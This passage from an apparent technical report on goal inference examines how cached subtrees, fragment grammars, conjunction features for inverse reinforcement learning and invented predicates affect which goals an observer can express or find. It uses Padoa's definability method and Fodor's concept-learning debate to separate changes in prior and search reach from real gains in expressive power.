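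The parameter $a$ takes a little probability from every cached item and gives it to fresh draws. If the ten conditions had all been different, the probability of a fresh draw would be 6/11, because when every cached item has been used only once, more new ones are likely. At $a = 1$ the model always makes a fresh draw and behaves like the plain grammar. At $a = 0$ the rule becomes the Dirichlet process, under which the probability of a fresh draw shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows, whatever the cache contains.

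Johnson and colleagues fit these models by repeatedly proposing a new analysis for a single sentence. They draw each proposal from a snapshot of the grammar in which every cached subtree is an ordinary rule. In the room example, the snapshot would gain the rule Condition → "red and ball", which replaces three steps with one. A cached subtree is therefore a defined primitive, much like an entry in DreamCoder's library, except that its probability changes with every use.

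The cache also affects the estimated probabilities of the original rules, because the model updates them only when it builds a subtree from scratch. If the model built "red and ball" once and copied it six times, the seven uses count once toward the estimate of how common "red" is. Linguists call this counting types instead of tokens, and Goldwater, Griffiths and Johnson (2011) show that a Pitman-Yor cache justifies it. This would be useful to an observer of agents, because seeing many agents collect red balls would make that one condition much more probable without making "red" much more probable in other conditions.

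Adaptor grammars recovered a good deal of linguistic structure from raw strings. A simple one segmented phonemic transcripts of speech to children that had no word boundaries marked. Of the words it proposed, 64% were correct, and it found 51% of the true words. Another split English verbs into stems and suffixes, and got 70% of 116,129 verb tokens right. Many of its errors were reasonable, such as splitting "eased" into "eas" and "ed", which lets the same stem produce "easing". These errors arise because the cache favors pieces that recombine well, which don't always match a linguist's analysis.

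### Deciding which parts stay open

An adaptor grammar caches only complete subtrees, so it can store "red and ball" but not "red and [shape]". *Fragment Grammars* (O'Donnell, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2009) removes this restriction. Its model generates an expression by picking a stored fragment, which may have blanks, and then filling each blank with another stored fragment or a newly built one.

If the room had many more shapes and ten agents each collected red objects of a different shape, a cache of whole conditions would hold ten items, each used once, and none would help with an eleventh shape. The model would need a fresh draw (6/11), then the right form (0.5), color (0.5) and shape. If it had stored the fragment "red and [shape]", used ten times, it could reuse the fragment with probability 9.5/11 and would then need only the shape, which makes the eleventh condition about six times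 more probable. If all ten agents had collected red balls, it would have been better to store the complete condition, because that leaves nothing to choose.

O'Donnell and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between storage and computation. Large fragments leave few choices to make but seldom fit a new case, while small ones fit many cases but leave more choices. Bayesian inference weighs the possible ways of dividing the corpus into fragments, so the data determine which parts of a fragment are left to be filled in. Compression selected among "red and ball", "red and [shape]" and "[color] and [shape]" by counting nodes. A fragment grammar can instead keep several of these at once, each with its own probability.

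### Sharing between programs

Liang, Jordan and Klein (2010), in *Learning Programs*, applied adaptor grammars to programs ten years before DreamCoder. Their model keeps one cache for each type of subprogram, such as functions from numbers to numbers, and draws the programs for many tasks from the same caches. Like DreamCoder, it rewrites programs into equivalent forms to expose the parts they share.

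For example, suppose one task maps (3, 2) to 2 and (7, 4) to 4, and another maps (3, 6) to 6 and (2, 4) to 4. The arithmetic programs $x - y + 1$ and $y/2 + x$ fit these examples, and so do min(x, y) and max(x, y). The arithmetic programs are individually shorter, but min and max differ only in the direction of a comparison, and after rewriting they share everything else. The min and max pair then has a log probability of −35.96, while the best version of the arithmetic pair has −42.89, so min and max are roughly a thousand times more probable as a pair.

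The main experiment used 24 text-editing tasks, each demonstrated a few times. Several programs usually fit the demonstrations. For example, a person who moves the cursor to the start of the word "statistics" might be looking for that word or for the next position after a space. Liang and colleagues compared three priors over programs: a uniform prior that treats all candidates alike, an independent prior that applies the caching model to each task separately, and a joint prior that shares the caches across tasks. The table gives the average percentage of errors on new cases.

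| Demonstrations per task | Uniform prior | Independent prior | Joint prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.6 | 25.4 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 20.9 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 12.1 | 3.4 |

Sharing helped most when there was little data, and by five demonstrations the uniform prior was slightly better. The independent prior did worst throughout, which Liang and colleagues attribute to its penalizing program size too heavily. An observer who relies on a length prior to choose among goals could have the same problem.

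In this experiment the researchers supplied a compact set of candidate programs that already matched the demonstrations, because random search would rarely have found any. Sharing therefore helped by improving the choice among these programs, not by speeding up the search. A cache of past goals would influence an observer's conclusions in the same way whenever the behavior is consistent with several goals.

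### Reward features built from conjunctions

Meanwhile, researchers in inverse reinforcement learning had a similar problem with features, the measured properties of a state from which they build a reward. Most methods of the time modeled the reward as a weighted sum of features, so someone had to choose features that could express the true reward in that form.

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) presents FIRL, an algorithm that starts from a large collection of simple features and combines the relevant ones with "and". *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Budhraja and Oates, 2016) describes FIRL as using regression trees and quadratic programming. A regression tree sorts states by a series of yes-or-no questions, so each path through it amounts to a conjunction, such as "speed is 4 and a police car is near".

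Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on simulated highway driving with two experts, a "lawful" driver who avoids speeding in the right lane and an "outlaw" who avoids speeding near police cars. FIRL's policy chose a different action from the lawful expert 22.9% of the time, compared with 27.0% for a leading linear method and 42.7% for a random policy. Its average speed was 2.31, close to the lawful expert's 2.41, while the linear method averaged 1.07.

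They also ran a rival method that builds new features but does not discard irrelevant ones. It did no better than the linear method until they started it from a single speed feature they knew to be relevant. Its average speed then matched the lawful expert's exactly, but it sometimes sped in the right lane, breaking one of the rules the expert followed.

A year later, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, dropped explicit conjunctions. Their method, GPIRL, fits a flexible nonlinear function of the supplied features and learns how much each one matters. It also allows for imperfect experts, whereas FIRL assumes that the expert acts optimally. However, GPIRL does not produce a formula that a person can read.

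### The Indian buffet process

*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) combines readable conjunctions with a probabilistic model of the expert. A state's reward is the sum of the weights of the conjunctions that are true there. The likelihood is the noisy choice rule, and the prior over sets of conjunctions is the Indian buffet process, which doesn't fix how many conjunctions there are.

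The name comes from a story about customers who walk along a buffet with endless dishes and sample dishes that earlier customers liked. In Choi and Kim's model the customers are atoms and the dishes are conjunctions. Atoms arrive one at a time, and atom $i$ does two things:

$$P(\text{join conjunction } j) = \frac{\zeta_j}{i}, \qquad \text{number of new conjunctions started} \sim \text{Poisson}\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{i}\right)$$

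Here $\zeta_j$ is the number of earlier atoms in conjunction $j$, and a Poisson distribution gives a random whole number with the stated average. In the room, with $\alpha = 1$, the atom "red" starts one conjunction on average. "Blue" then joins each of those with probability 1/2 and starts an average of 1/2 new conjunctions. "Ball" and "cube" start an average of 1/3 and 1/4 new conjunctions, respectively. The expected total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.1 conjunctions. With 128 atoms it would be only about 5.4, so the prior strongly favors short lists of features.

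A coin flip then decides whether each atom appears plainly or negated. A further switch can turn an atom off everywhere, which favors rewards that depend on few atoms. The fitting algorithm starts from a guess and repeatedly proposes small changes: switching an atom off, negating it, moving it in or out of a conjunction, adding conjunctions or adjusting a weight. It keeps or rejects each change according to how well the resulting reward explains the expert's actions. The algorithm also infers the number of features.

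### Results on grids and taxis

Choi and Kim first tested their method on a 32-by-32 grid of cells with colored objects scattered over it. Each atom is true when the nearest object of some color is closer than some distance, so four colors give 128 atoms. The true reward was 1 within three cells of the first color and two cells of the second, −2 near the first color but not the second, and 0 elsewhere. In the example they print, the method found four conjunctions, while FIRL used 21. Two of the four matched the true conditions exactly, and the other two included a third color that did not affect the reward.

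With an optimal expert, the rewards the method learned led to better policies than FIRL's and about as good as GPIRL's. The method beat both when the expert sometimes acted at random. On a simulated highway with 31 atoms, it again beat FIRL but did slightly worse than GPIRL.

The final test used 500 real trips by ten San Francisco taxis, covering 1,137 miles on a map of 20,531 road segments. The atoms described road type, speed limit, number of lanes, whether the street was one-way, and the angle of each turn. The method had to predict the driver's route from the start and destination of a trip.

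| Method | Correct turns (%) | Correct share of route (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1 | 32.9 |
| Earlier Bayesian method, atoms only | 85.0 | 46.9 |
| Conjunctions with buffet prior | 86.3 | 48.7 |

The middle row is the best comparison because that method had the same atoms but could not combine them. Conjunctions added 1.3 percentage points for turns and 1.8 for routes, a small gain compared with what the atoms alone had added over the shortest path. Several of the nine learned features are single atoms. The largest penalty, −2.40, is for a hard left turn.

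The drivers also seemed to prefer primary streets to highways, which Choi and Kim attribute to the short trips, 2.27 miles on average. None of the atoms describes traffic, so if some drivers were avoiding congestion, the method could represent that only as a dislike of certain road types, speed limits or turns. A reader could not tell from the prediction scores that this had happened.

### What "unbounded" means

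A cache can grow forever, but it can only contain what the base grammar can generate. If the base grammar gives a condition zero probability, that condition never enters the cache, because every item there is either a draw from the base grammar or a copy of an earlier item. In the example with ten conditions, the probability of "heavy" is 2.5/11 × 0, and it stays zero after any number of agents.

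Johnson and colleagues build this property into their definition of an adaptor, which turns one distribution into others "with the same support", meaning that all of them give nonzero probability to the same set of trees. The property carries over to fragment grammars, because the same rules fill the blanks. Conditions that the grammar could generate also never become impossible, because a fresh draw remains possible as long as $a$ or $b$ is above zero.

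The cache does make a search limited to twenty draws better at finding goals like the old ones and worse at finding the rest. When an observer samples conditions from the base grammar, "red and ball" and "blue and ball" each take eight draws on average to appear. After the ten conditions, with the cache held fixed, "red and ball" takes fewer than two draws on average and "blue and ball" takes about 35.

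Liang and colleagues' model contains a partial exception. While building a subprogram, it puts a placeholder for that subprogram in the cache. If a later step copies the placeholder, the program refers to itself, a form of recursion that their plain grammar of finite trees cannot express. Liang and colleagues exclude such programs because recursion complicates inference. Even if these programs were included, a loop could still test only a ball's color and shape.

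Each atom can appear plainly, appear with "not", or be absent, so $m$ atoms allow at most $3^m$ conjunctions. The room's four atoms allow 81, but these express only ten different conditions (counting one that is never true), because each object is either red or blue and either a ball or a cube. The 18 taxi atoms allow about 387 million conjunctions, and the grid's 128 atoms about $10^{61}$. Choi and Kim acknowledge that the number of conjunctions is limited, and explain that they treat the number of features as unbounded in their prior because the same conjunction may occur more than once in the list and any number of entries may be empty.

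The corresponding set of rewards is also fixed before the method sees any behavior. A conjunction that mentions every atom, plainly or with "not", is true for exactly one combination of truth values, so giving each such conjunction its own weight can produce any reward that depends only on the atoms' current truth values. Budhraja and Oates fed the reward values from successive rounds of Choi and Kim's algorithm into an evolved neural network. This allows more complicated combinations, but two states with the same truth values give the network the same inputs, so its output is the same for both.

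### Selecting features or learning them

Hahn and Zoubir (2017), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making*, argue that Choi and Kim's method is better described as feature selection than feature learning, because it assumes that the features of the reward are already known. Choi and Kim acknowledge that a domain expert must supply every indicator that might influence the reward and call this "a small assumption", but for the agent that collects heavy objects, supplying the right indicator is the whole problem.

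Compared with the linear methods of its day, though, the approach did add new goal hypotheses. If a reward is a plain sum with one weight per atom, the rewards for a red ball and a blue cube always add up to the same total as the rewards for a red cube and a blue ball, because both pairs contain each atom once. A reward of one for red balls and zero for everything else breaks this rule, so no choice of weights can express it. Adding the conjunction "red and ball" as a feature allows a weighted sum to express it.

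But the new hypotheses came from the designers' decision to allow "and" and "not". The data only determined which of the permitted conjunctions the method used. That selection is still very useful, since there are $10^{61}$ conjunctions to choose from and the resulting formulas are short enough for a person to check. Levine and colleagues had pointed out that constructed features also carry over to any new environment where their component features are well defined. Hahn and Zoubir's objection therefore seems right about the atoms but too harsh about the combinations.

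Their own model uses the buffet process differently. It treats each observation as a list of numbers, such as speeds and positions, and represents that list as a weighted mixture of hidden patterns. The buffet process governs how many patterns there are and which numbers each one involves. Each pattern makes certain actions more likely, and the method learns the patterns and their actions together. No expert has to name the patterns, although someone still has to choose which numbers to record. The model predicts actions directly instead of inferring a reward, so it learns causes of behavior but not a goal.

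### More agents with the same features

Other nonparametric work on inverse reinforcement learning lets the number of goals in the data grow but keeps the set of features fixed. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, dropped the assumption that all the recorded behavior comes from an agent with a single reward function. They used a Dirichlet process to group the recordings by reward function, without fixing the number of groups.

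Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, took up the same idea. They simulated experts in a ten-by-ten grid of colored objects, with 16 fixed features recording the colors of the two nearest objects. One type of expert was drawn to red and another to blue. After 500 rounds of sampling, the method found both types and assigned all 20 trajectories correctly. In a test with the same settings that stopped after 300 rounds, it inferred three types, so the inferred number of goals can depend on how long the sampler runs.

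With a third type of expert, drawn to black, the accuracy of the assignments fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The default grid contained no blue objects, so the experts who loved blue merely avoided red. Another grid had all three colors, but the experts' paths still overlapped too much for the sampler to separate them. Katupilla and Lakshminath conclude that the method was limited by how distinctly the experts behaved.

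Each new type in such a model is a new set of weights on the old features, which can hide a missing atom. Suppose the heavy objects are red balls in half the rooms and blue cubes in the other half, and one agent collects the heavy objects in every room. Even with a feature for every combination of color and shape, no single set of weights explains why the agent fetches blue cubes in some rooms and ignores them in others. A model that can add types would attribute the recordings to two agents, one that collects red balls and one that collects blue cubes.

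## What a new primitive adds: shorter programs, wider search or new goals

Adding a term to a goal language can have three effects. It can make goals that use the term more probable under the prior. It can change which goals a limited search reaches, because some programs get shorter. It can also let the language express goals that no program, however long, could express before. The libraries and caches described so far have the first two effects. Both are easy to mistake for the third, because the observer starts proposing goals it had never proposed before.

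### Prior and reach

In the room with the marked zone, naming "red and ball" shortened a 15-node goal program to 11 nodes and made the search for it about 34,000 times smaller. It also raised the program's weight under the length prior by the same factor. This matters even to an observer with unlimited time, who still needs the prior to choose between goals that fit the behavior equally well.

Which goals the observer can find depends on its search budget. Suppose it can test 400 trillion candidates and starts with the shortest. With sixteen symbols, that covers every program of up to 12 nodes, about 300 trillion if any sequence of symbols counts as a program. Adding the new primitive as a seventeenth symbol raises that number to about 619 trillion, so the observer can be sure of covering only programs of up to 11 nodes. Those now include the goal about red balls, but the observer may miss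 some 12-node goals that don't use the new primitive and that it was sure to find before.

A new primitive can change the choice among candidate programs without widening the search for them. Liang and colleagues supplied the candidate programs for their text-editing tasks, so their shared caches changed only the choice among those programs. In the ball-launching test, Davidson and colleagues also supplied the candidates but used no prior, so naming parts of those programs would not have changed the method's answers.

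### Two conditions on a definition

In logic, a new term is only an abbreviation if it meets two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in its entry on definitions. Let $L$ be the old language and $L^+$ the same language with the new term and its definition added.

- **Eliminability:** for every formula of $L^+$, there is a formula of $L$ that is provably equivalent to it in $L^+$.
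- **Conservativeness:** $L^+$ proves no formula of $L$ that $L$ could not already prove.

For goal programs, eliminability means that every program containing the new name can be rewritten in the old language without changing the score it gives any trajectory. Conservativeness means that adding the name does not make any new statement about the old terms provable.

The name red_ball(x), defined as "red(x) and ball(x)", meets both conditions. Replacing the name with its definition wherever it occurs eliminates it. In a layered library, substitution starts with the newest name and works backward. Each definition uses only older terms, so the process ends with a program made of atoms and operators, as when DreamCoder's five-call sorting program expands into 32 calls. The definition is also conservative, because it does not constrain which objects are red or which are balls. The same reasoning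 applies to every defined primitive, so none adds expressive power, however much it shortens programs.

A careless addition can violate conservativeness. Suppose a system adds heavy(x) with the rules that all balls are heavy and all heavy things are red. These rules imply that all balls are red, a claim in the old vocabulary that is false in the room. Adding heavy(x) without rules is conservative, but heavy(x) is a new atom because it cannot be eliminated.

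Both conditions are relative to the old language. If programs could already read each object's mass, heavy(x) might abbreviate "mass(x) is over five kilograms" and would be a defined primitive. According to the encyclopedia entry, a defined predicate may still be a new conceptual resource in some sense, though it adds no new truth conditions for whole sentences. Only the truth conditions matter here, because a goal is a whole program.

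### The twin-situations proof

The claim that no program over the designers' atoms can express a goal about weight now has a short proof. Take two rooms that each contain one blue cube, heavy in one room and light in the other. In both rooms the agent makes the same moves and carries the cube into the zone. The label history is then the same for both:

| Moment | red | blue | ball | cube | in_zone |
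|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | false | true | false | true | false |
| Agent lifts the cube | false | true | false | true | false |
| End | false | true | false | true | true |

The two trajectories are twin situations, meaning that they have the same label history but differ in something the agent may care about. Write $h(\tau)$ for the label history of a trajectory $\tau$. For every program $g$ built from the atoms and operators,

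$$h(\tau) = h(\tau') \;\Rightarrow\; g(\tau) = g(\tau')$$

The proof builds up from small programs to large ones:

1. A single atom reads one cell of the table, and the tables are identical.
2. An operator computes its value from the values of its parts. If the parts have the same values in both situations, so does the whole. This includes "for every x" and "at the end", because the twins have the same list of objects and the same moments.
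3. A defined primitive expands into atoms and operators, so the two steps above cover it.

The collector's goal is that an object ends up in the zone if and only if it is heavy. Under that goal, the first trajectory scores one and the second scores zero. Every program over the atoms gives both trajectories the same score, so no such program expresses the goal.

The proof holds for programs of any length and for any operators that take only labels as input. It therefore covers weighted sums of conjunctions of labels, and neural networks whose only input is labels. Letting a program pick out an object by its position in a list would not help either, because the object in that position has the same labels in the twin room.

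Weight has no effect on how the agent moves, so any given plan produces the same label history in both rooms, and each program over the atoms gives it the same value. The observer's noisy choice rule therefore predicts the same behavior in both rooms, but the agent fetches the heavy cube and leaves the light one.

### Padoa's method

This proof is a version of a method that the logician Alessandro Padoa presented in Paris in 1900. To show that the other terms of a theory cannot define a term $R$, one gives two models of the theory that differ only in $R$ (Hodges, 2007, *Tarski on Padoa's method*). A model is a situation in which everything the theory asserts is true. Here the models are the two rooms, and $R$ is "heavy".

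The method also works where the gap in the vocabulary is less obvious. Hodges describes a 1926 example in which Lindenbaum asks whether "a lies strictly between b and c" can be defined on the number line using only equality of distances. Lindenbaum sorts the numbers into classes, putting two numbers in the same class if their difference is rational. He leaves one class in place, shifts a second by an irrational distance $r$, and continues through the rest so that equal distances stay equal. If a point of the second class lay between two points of the first class that are less than $r$ apart, the shift moves it past both. Betweenness has changed while equality of distances has not, so equality of distances can't define betweenness. A goal language with only that relation could not express "stay between the two posts".

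The result of Padoa's method depends on the theory assumed. In the collector's training rooms, an object is heavy exactly when it is a red ball. If the observer treats this as a law, no two models agree on color and shape but differ in weight, so "red and ball" is a valid definition of "heavy". Such a pair of models exists only if the observer allows that a blue cube could be heavy. The inference to "red balls" is therefore correct in the training rooms but goes wrong in rooms where the law fails.

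Finding twins proves that a term is missing, but a term can also be missing when no twins exist. Padoa claimed that the method would expose every undefinable term. Hodges gives a counterexample in second-order arithmetic, where a certain set of numbers is the same in every model although no formula defines it. Beth's definability theorem rules out such cases in classical first-order logic, because it shows that if a theory fixes the meaning of a term in every model, some formula defines that term.

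### Universal languages

Adding operators to a Turing-universal language can't increase its expressive power, because the language can already express every possible computation. Such a language can be very simple. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) gives the example of Rule 110, which consists of a row of black and white squares and eight rules for updating them.

However, a program can only compute from its input. If the input is the label history, a universal program receives the same input in twin situations, so it gives the same output for both. Rule and Piantadosi mention a relevant result from information theory, roughly that computation can rearrange or delete information but cannot create it. The labels don't include weight, so no amount of computation on them will recover it.

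If programs instead receive the full raw state of the room, including each object's mass, a universal language can express every computable goal from the start. A new term can then affect only the prior over goals and which goals the search can reach, though that effect may still be large. If weight has to be worked out from thousands of sensor readings, a search might never find the program for it, so predicates that read raw observations can be valuable even when the language could already express the goal in principle.

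### When a new operator adds power

Some languages fall between these extremes because their programs receive the right information but have operators too weak to use it. Suppose the goal language had no "for every x", so that a program had to list the objects it applied to. A program that lists ten objects doesn't cover an eleventh, so no such program can express "collect all the red things" for rooms of every size. Adding the quantifier makes this possible without any new labels.

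Recursion can add power in the same way. Cropper and Dumančić (2020) illustrate this in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* with the problem of finding which points in a network are reachable from which others. Suppose the atom door(a, b) records that a door connects rooms a and b, and an agent may leave a ball in any room reachable from the entrance. Without recursion, a program needs a separate rule for each number of doors between rooms, so four rules cover rooms up to four doors away but not five. With recursion, two rules cover every distance: b is reachable from a if a door connects them, or if a door connects a to some room from which b is reachable.

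This example has no twins, because two buildings with the same doors have the same reachable rooms. The labels therefore leave out nothing that matters. Padoa's method would not detect the problem, because the missing primitive is an operator, not an atom.

Whether recursion adds power depends on what the language already contains. In Peano arithmetic, the standard formal theory of whole numbers, one can define powers by the equations $m^0 = 1$ and $m^{n+1} = m^n \cdot m$, which define each power in terms of the previous one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theorem of arithmetic converts this into an ordinary definition, so any statement that uses powers can be rewritten without them. Similarly, DreamCoder's designers had already supplied recursion, and when the system discovered *map*, it named a common pattern of using it.

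| What programs receive | Operators | Effect of a term that reads something new | Effect of a new operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Weak | Can add goals | Can add goals |
| Labels only | Universal | Can add goals | Prior and reach only |
| Full raw state | Weak | Nothing left to read | Can add goals |
| Full raw state | Universal | Nothing left to read | Prior and reach only |

### Necessary and useful invention

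Inductive logic programming is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns logical rules from examples and a supplied set of background relations. Its researchers call adding new terms predicate invention, and *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2021) defines two versions of it. Invention is *necessary* if no hypothesis in the permitted space solves the problem without an invented term. It is *useful* if some solution with an invented term has fewer literals (the individual conditions and conclusions in the rules) than any solution without one.

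A standard example of useful invention is learning "grandparent" from "mother" and "father". Without invention, the system needs a rule for each combination, such as a mother's mother or a mother's father, which makes four rules with 12 literals in total. If it invents a term that covers both mothers and fathers, which we would call "parent", it needs three rules with seven literals in total. The invented term is a defined primitive, because substituting its definition gives back the original four rules.

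Quicksort is a better candidate for necessary invention. The algorithm splits a list around a chosen element, sorts the two parts and joins them. Cropper and Dumančić point out that a learner without relations for splitting and joining would have to invent them. Each of these relations works through a list by calling itself, so replacing its name with its definition always leaves another call to it. Such relations can add power to a language whose rules could otherwise call only the target and the background relations, much as recursion did for the building. But they give the language no information about the list beyond what the background relations already provide.

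The formal definition of "necessary" also includes cases that involve only reach. Cropper and Morel used their system, POPPI, to learn how to move a simulated robot a given number of steps to the right, using a single-step relation. For 16 steps, the plan without invention is one rule with 17 literals. With invention, the system can define a term for four steps and use it four times, which takes 10 literals. The experiment allowed at most five conditions per rule, which ruled out the 17-literal plan and made invention necessary. But the four-step term expands easily into the longer plan. The same size limit in a goal language would make a library appear to add a new goal.

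POPPI did much better than an otherwise similar system that could not invent terms. Metagol, an older system that chains two steps at a time, can move the robot 16 steps with four rules if it can reuse invented terms, but needs 15 rules if it can't. Cropper and Morel also ran POPPI on ten programming puzzles where invention should not help, and its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the version without invention. Learning to find a duplicate in a list took 91 seconds instead of 48, and learning to compute a list's length took 25 instead of 16. These slowdowns come from searching a larger space, and they seem modest compared with the gains on the other tasks.

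### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used a similar limit to argue that people cannot learn fundamentally new concepts. Fodor held that thought takes place in an internal language, and the 1975 version of the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about it and testing them against experience.
2. A learner can only form hypotheses in the internal language it already has.
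3. A correct hypothesis must therefore express the concept in terms the learner already has.
4. So no one can learn a language with more expressive power than the one they started with.

In a typical experiment, participants see shapes of various colors and sizes and work out that a "dax" is anything small or red. Fodor argued that they must already be able to think "small or red" to test that hypothesis. The experiment changes what they believe about the word "dax", and Fodor called this belief fixation.

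Rule and Piantadosi trace how the argument became more radical. In 1981 Fodor added that hardly any single-word concepts can be defined in terms of others, so nearly all of them, famously including "carburetor", must be innate. In 2008 he extended the argument to combinations of concepts, arguing that testing whether something is "green or triangular" requires thinking of things as green or triangular, which already counts as having the concept.

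Fodor's premises hold by design for the observer in the room, since it learns by testing programs and can only test those in its own language. Data can change the probabilities of these programs but cannot give a probability to a goal that none of them expresses. People may learn in other ways, so the replies to Fodor are mostly about whether his premises are true of people. Carey (2011), a critic of Fodor, accepts part of his diagnosis in *Precis of the origin of concepts*, observing that researchers who study concept learning do not try to explain where the features in their models come from.

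### Luck, chunks and degrees of possession

Deigan (2023), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, challenges the idea that anyone who tests a hypothesis must already have the concept. Deigan argues that Fodor assumes doing something implies being able to do it. A beginner may hit a bullseye by luck without being able to hit bullseyes. Many models of learning draw hypotheses at random, so a learner may think of the right one once by luck and have no reliable way to think of it again. If the hypothesis does well and the learner names it, the learner gains a new ability.

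This answers the circularity objection well, at least for learners that sample at random. But the random draw came from a distribution that already gave the hypothesis some probability, so in the terms used here, the learner gains reach. An observer drawing programs at random from the room's grammar could find and keep "blue and ball", but it would never draw "heavy".

Rule and Piantadosi accept that expressive power cannot grow. They argue that human minds are Turing-universal, since people learn universal formal systems and reason about how those systems behave. If so, people have no expressive power left to gain, and learning a concept must mean something other than gaining it. Fodor's conclusion would then be true, but it would not show that concept learning is impossible.

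The argument applies to concepts as computations, which is how Rule and Piantadosi treat them, but not to what people can sense. Two flowers that differ only in their ultraviolet markings look identical to the naked human eye, whatever the brain can compute. A person needs an ultraviolet camera to supply the missing input before they can sort the flowers.

Their next argument concerns limited minds. A learner that can combine at most five symbols at once can't directly form a concept that needs six, but it can form two chunks of three symbols, name each, and combine the names to get the same concept. The same applies in the goal language, where "red(x) and ball(x)" takes five nodes. An observer limited to five nodes could state that condition but not its negation, "anything except a red ball", which takes six. Once the observer has a one-node name for the condition, the negation takes two.

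Rule and Piantadosi describe chunking as an increase in the expressive power of a mind with limited resources. In this report, expressive power covers programs of any length, so chunking counts as an increase in reach instead. The difference is mostly one of terminology, but it matters when someone reports that a library has made a system "more expressive". Fodor accepted that changes in memory or other limits could make new thoughts available, but considered this irrelevant to the theoretical question. It does matter for people and for any observer with limited search, and chunking may well account for much of what we ordinarily call learning a concept.

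Rule and Piantadosi also replace the yes-or-no question of whether someone has a concept with a measure:

$$\text{degree of possession of } c = T(c) - R(c)$$

Here $T(c)$ is the total information needed to specify the concept, and $R(c)$ is how much of it the learner still has to get from outside. They illustrate this with a word processor. The text of *The Hobbit* contains about 587,000 bits, and a typist using an ordinary word processor must supply all of them. If the program had an unlabeled button for each of the 19 chapters, the typist would need to supply only the order of the buttons, about 57 bits.

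In the room, "red and ball" has 20 bits of content, counting five nodes at four bits each. Before the observer names it, $R$ is also 20 bits. Afterwards $R$ is about 4, so the degree of possession rises from zero to about 16. Even a change in the probabilities of existing hypotheses alters $R$, and on this view the belief fixation that Fodor dismissed is a form of concept learning. Such learning fails when a concept lies outside everything a system can build from its terms. Rule and Piantadosi set $R(c)$ to infinity in that case, because no amount of information will select the concept. For the observer, $R$ is infinite for "heavy", and naming combinations of colors and shapes does not change that.

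### Bootstrapping

In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), Carey proposes that children can build new primitives by a process other than combining old ones. Her main example is number. Young children learn to recite "one, two, three, four, five" before they know what most of the words mean. They learn the first few meanings separately, by matching each word to small sets of objects. Then they notice that moving to the next word goes with adding one object, and they extend this pattern to the whole list. Carey calls this process Quinian bootstrapping. The memorized words serve as placeholders that acquire meanings later.

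The philosopher Georges Rey objected that children must already have been able to express the number concepts. Rule and Piantadosi report his distinction between "functioning psychological expressive power", which bootstrapping can increase, and "semantic expressive power", which it can't. This is close to the distinction between reach and expressive power. Carey replied that if having a concept only means being able to develop it, then everyone has every concept from birth and the claim is empty. That is a fair objection to calling such concepts innate, but it doesn't show that the language itself has grown.

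In *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, Das, Cheyette and colleagues turned Carey's account into a computational model that represents each stage of a child's knowledge as a small programming language. The child begins with two number systems, one that tracks sets of up to about four objects exactly and one that estimates larger quantities. Neither can represent exactly seven. Once the child knows "one", "two" and "three", the model can detect that each step from one word to the next matches the addition of one object. Storing this relation takes less memory than storing three unrelated meanings. The model then generalizes the relation by creating a new type of number, defined by the words themselves, in which "five" means one more than "four".

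The model explains why children make the leap to larger numbers after "three" and not after "two". By then there are two matching steps instead of one. It also predicts that extra practice in counting from one to three makes the leap come earlier, even for children who already know those words, and a training study had found this effect.

The model is less decisive on Fodor's challenge, because the 75 candidate languages that Das and colleagues searched included the final stage from the beginning. They answer Fodor by separating the number systems, which have limited expressive power, from a general grammar that can define new types but is difficult to access. In this account, the number systems gain expressive power because they come to represent exact quantities they could not represent before. The child as a whole gains easier access to those quantities, which the general grammar could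 already express. Bootstrapping explains how a learner might find the right extension without searching blindly, which is a large part of the practical problem.

### Learning without testing hypotheses

The premise most relevant to the missing atom is that all learning is hypothesis testing. Rule and Piantadosi review arguments against it by Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence, who point out that people also learn by memorizing, association and being told things. In *How to Acquire a Concept*, Margolis (1998) argues that even a concept with no internal structure can be learned. In Margolis and Laurence's later version, a child sees a dog for the first time, notices that its shape is unfamiliar, and sets up a new mental symbol for that kind of thing. The child also assumes that members of a kind share some hidden nature. Over time the symbol comes to respond reliably to dogs, and on Fodor's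 own theory of meaning, that connection makes it the concept of a dog.

The child never has to define "dog" in terms of older concepts, so this reply does concern expressive power, at least that of the language in which the child thinks. The child's eyes already respond to differences that none of its concepts capture, and learning connects a new symbol to one of those differences. Margolis and Laurence regard their account as a sketch, and Rule and Piantadosi note that it applies most naturally to kinds such as animals. A system does something similar when it trains a predicate on camera images and adds it to a goal language as a new term, without composing it from the old atoms.

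Such a process needs an input that varies with the missing property. In the room, that could be a scale under the floor or the sound an object makes when the agent puts it down. If the observer receives only labels, the agent's choices are the only evidence that depends on weight. Rule and Piantadosi describe Daniel Weiskopf's proposal that someone who knows a sandwich only as "the thing I had for lunch" can introduce a symbol for that kind of thing and then think about it independently of lunch. The observer could likewise introduce a symbol for whatever property the fetched objects share. It could apply the symbol to the cubes it has watched the agent carry, but it couldn't tell which of two new blue cubes the symbol applied to until the agent picked one up.

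## How learned primitives come to restate the goals already favored

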